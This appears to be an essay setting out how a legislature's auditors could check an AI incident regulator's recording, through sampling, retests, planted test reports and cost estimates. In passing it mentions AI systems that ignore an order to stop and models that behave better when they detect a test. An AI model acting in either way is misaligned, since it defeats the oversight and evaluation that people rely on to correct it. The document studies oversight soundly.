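A hypothetical regulator receives 400 incident reports a year, accepts 25 as serious and marks 60 cases as resolved. Its auditors work for the legislature's audit office and get a copy of every report as it arrives.

At the end of the year, the auditors read the original text of all 400 reports without seeing how officials classified them, spending about 15 minutes on each. They then choose 40 for a full review: the 25 that officials accepted as serious, and 15 others whose text mentions a death, hospital treatment, stolen model weights or a system that ignored an order to stop. Two reviewers independently classify each of these cases, using the developer's logs and interviews with the people who reported the harm.

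Suppose the auditors agree with all 25 of the regulator's serious cases and find that five of the other 15 were serious too. That leaves 360 reports that looked minor on a quick reading. A report can look minor even when the harm was serious, so the auditors draw 120 of the 360 at random and check the underlying evidence in the same way. In two of those 120, the company had described a software fault and officials had asked no questions, but the logs show that somebody was injured.

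Two cases in a third of the 360 remaining reports suggest about six in all. The estimated number of serious incidents is therefore 25 + 5 + 6 = 36, and the regulator's estimated recording rate is 25 ÷ 36, or 69 per cent. The estimate is rough. Two cases in the sample could mean anywhere from two to 18 among the 360, so the recording rate could be as low as 52 per cent or as high as 78. Even at 78 per cent, the regulator would have missed more than a fifth of the serious incidents reported to it.

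If the auditors had found nothing in the 120 files, as many as seven serious incidents could still have been hidden among the 360. That is a large number for a regulator that has recorded only 25 serious cases. When an audit finds no incidents, the auditors should also publish how many it could have missed.

They also retest a random 15 of the 60 resolved cases. Each retest repeats the original failure on the version of the product customers now use, with enough trials to detect the fault if it remains. If all 15 pass, up to nine of the 60 remedies could still have failed, at 95% confidence. A retest can't help if the company has withdrawn the product, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

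Some of the auditors need security clearance and a legal right to see the developers' evidence, including evidence the regulator never requested. Otherwise officials could keep an embarrassing case out of the audit by marking it secret. The cleared auditors also check the regulator's count of completed tests against the records of each test, in case the regulator counted a short re-run of old questions as a new evaluation. They write a full report for a legislative committee and a public version that, like METR's, identifies every conclusion that depends on evidence they had to leave out.

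### Planted test reports

None of these checks can find a report that officials turned away before anyone logged it, so the auditors send in 24 invented reports during the year and follow what happens to them. Researchers in India did this with invented crimes, and New York's state auditors did it with test calls. In 2026, GAO tested undercover whether leading AI platforms would help plan an attack. GAO was testing products, not a regulator, but it showed that an audit office can run covert tests of AI.

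If officials lose or reject one valid report in ten, 24 tests have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one such failure. The chance is much lower if the problem affects only one route into the agency. With six tests each for the online form, the telephone line, the whistleblower channel and the developers' portal, auditors would have only a 47 per cent chance of noticing that one call in ten to the telephone line is lost. They would almost certainly notice if half the calls were lost.

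Auditors can also submit test reports in pairs that describe the same harm. One might state in its first sentence that a patient was injured, while the other gives that fact on the fourth page of a technical log. If officials accept the first report and reject the second, their decisions depend on how the harm is presented.

A planted report can waste time that officials need for a real emergency, and it may damage a company that did nothing wrong. Filing one may also be illegal, so the legislature would need to authorise the tests. The audit office should withdraw each report before the regulator contacts a company or takes any other action. Planting reports through the developers' portal requires a developer that agrees to take part and keep the test secret. Afterwards, the auditors would have to tell the regulator which reports were planted, so that it doesn't count them in the annual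 total.

Officials may learn to recognise the invented test reports and treat them with special care, for example if every one comes from a new email address and has perfect spelling. Auditors can reduce this risk by basing each test on a real report from an earlier year, with the names and details changed.

### What the plan costs

The hours in the table are guesses, but they show where the work lies.

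| Part of the audit | Hours | Distortion it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading all 400 reports | 100 | Obvious harms filed as minor | Harms that the text leaves out |
| Full review of 40 cases | 960 | Downgrading of the gravest reports | Grave harms described as small faults |
| Random sample of 120 others | 720 | Downgrading hidden by bland wording | Errors too rare to appear in the sample |
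| 24 planted reports | 240 | Reports that officials lose or turn away | Favours to companies that officials know |
| 15 retests | 900 | Cases closed on an untested promise | Faults that appear only in unusual conditions |
| Work on secret evidence | 300 | Padded test counts and secrecy used as cover | Evidence that nobody created or kept |

The total is 3,220 hours, or about two people working full time for a year. Writing the report and hearing the regulator's objections might take a third person. METR's assessment of one question at one company took just over half a person-year, so this estimate does not seem too high. Three auditors would be about 2 per cent of the staff of a body the size of the EU's AI Office.

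Three auditors would be hard to justify for a state office with ten employees. Such an office could have the reading, the full review and the planted reports every year, and the other parts one year in three, which would cut the average cost by about 40 per cent. The audit office should pick that year at random and announce it afterwards, because officials who knew the schedule could be careful in that year only. A small office will probably receive far fewer than 400 reports, in which case the auditors can read every file in full.

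The audit also takes up the regulator's time, since its staff have to find files and answer questions instead of investigating incidents. The legislature should pay for that time separately from the enforcement budget, so that the audit doesn't reduce the number of companies the regulator can investigate.

### Auditors who game their own figures

Audit offices also publish statistics about themselves. GAO, for example, reports the share of its recommendations that agencies carry out. An auditor under pressure to raise that share could recommend what the agency was about to do anyway. An auditor who had to show many errors could count every borderline case as a downgrading. One who had to finish more audits could avoid the difficult files, as Eckhouse's model predicts for police officers.

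Auditors can remove some of these opportunities by publishing, before they see any files, how many they will check, how they will select them and what will count as an error. They then cannot keep sampling until they find an error, or stop as soon as they have a clean result.

Someone outside the team could also measure the auditors' accuracy by slipping ten files with known downgrading into the pile. If the auditors catch only seven, the audit probably misses errors in the real files too, though ten files are too few to estimate how many. Adding ten correctly classified files would show whether the auditors also raise false alarms. Paying the auditors for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would then give them a reason to avoid both missed errors and false alarms.

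A second audit office could also recheck 16 of the 160 fully reviewed files, chosen at random. National audit offices already review one another's work, so this wouldn't need a new institution. Any check on the second office could be much smaller again, and officials who wanted to hide a downgraded incident would need help from people with different employers. The regulator should also have the right to publish a reply, with secret details removed, whenever the auditors overrule it, so that readers can see whether the disagreement was about the facts or the definition.
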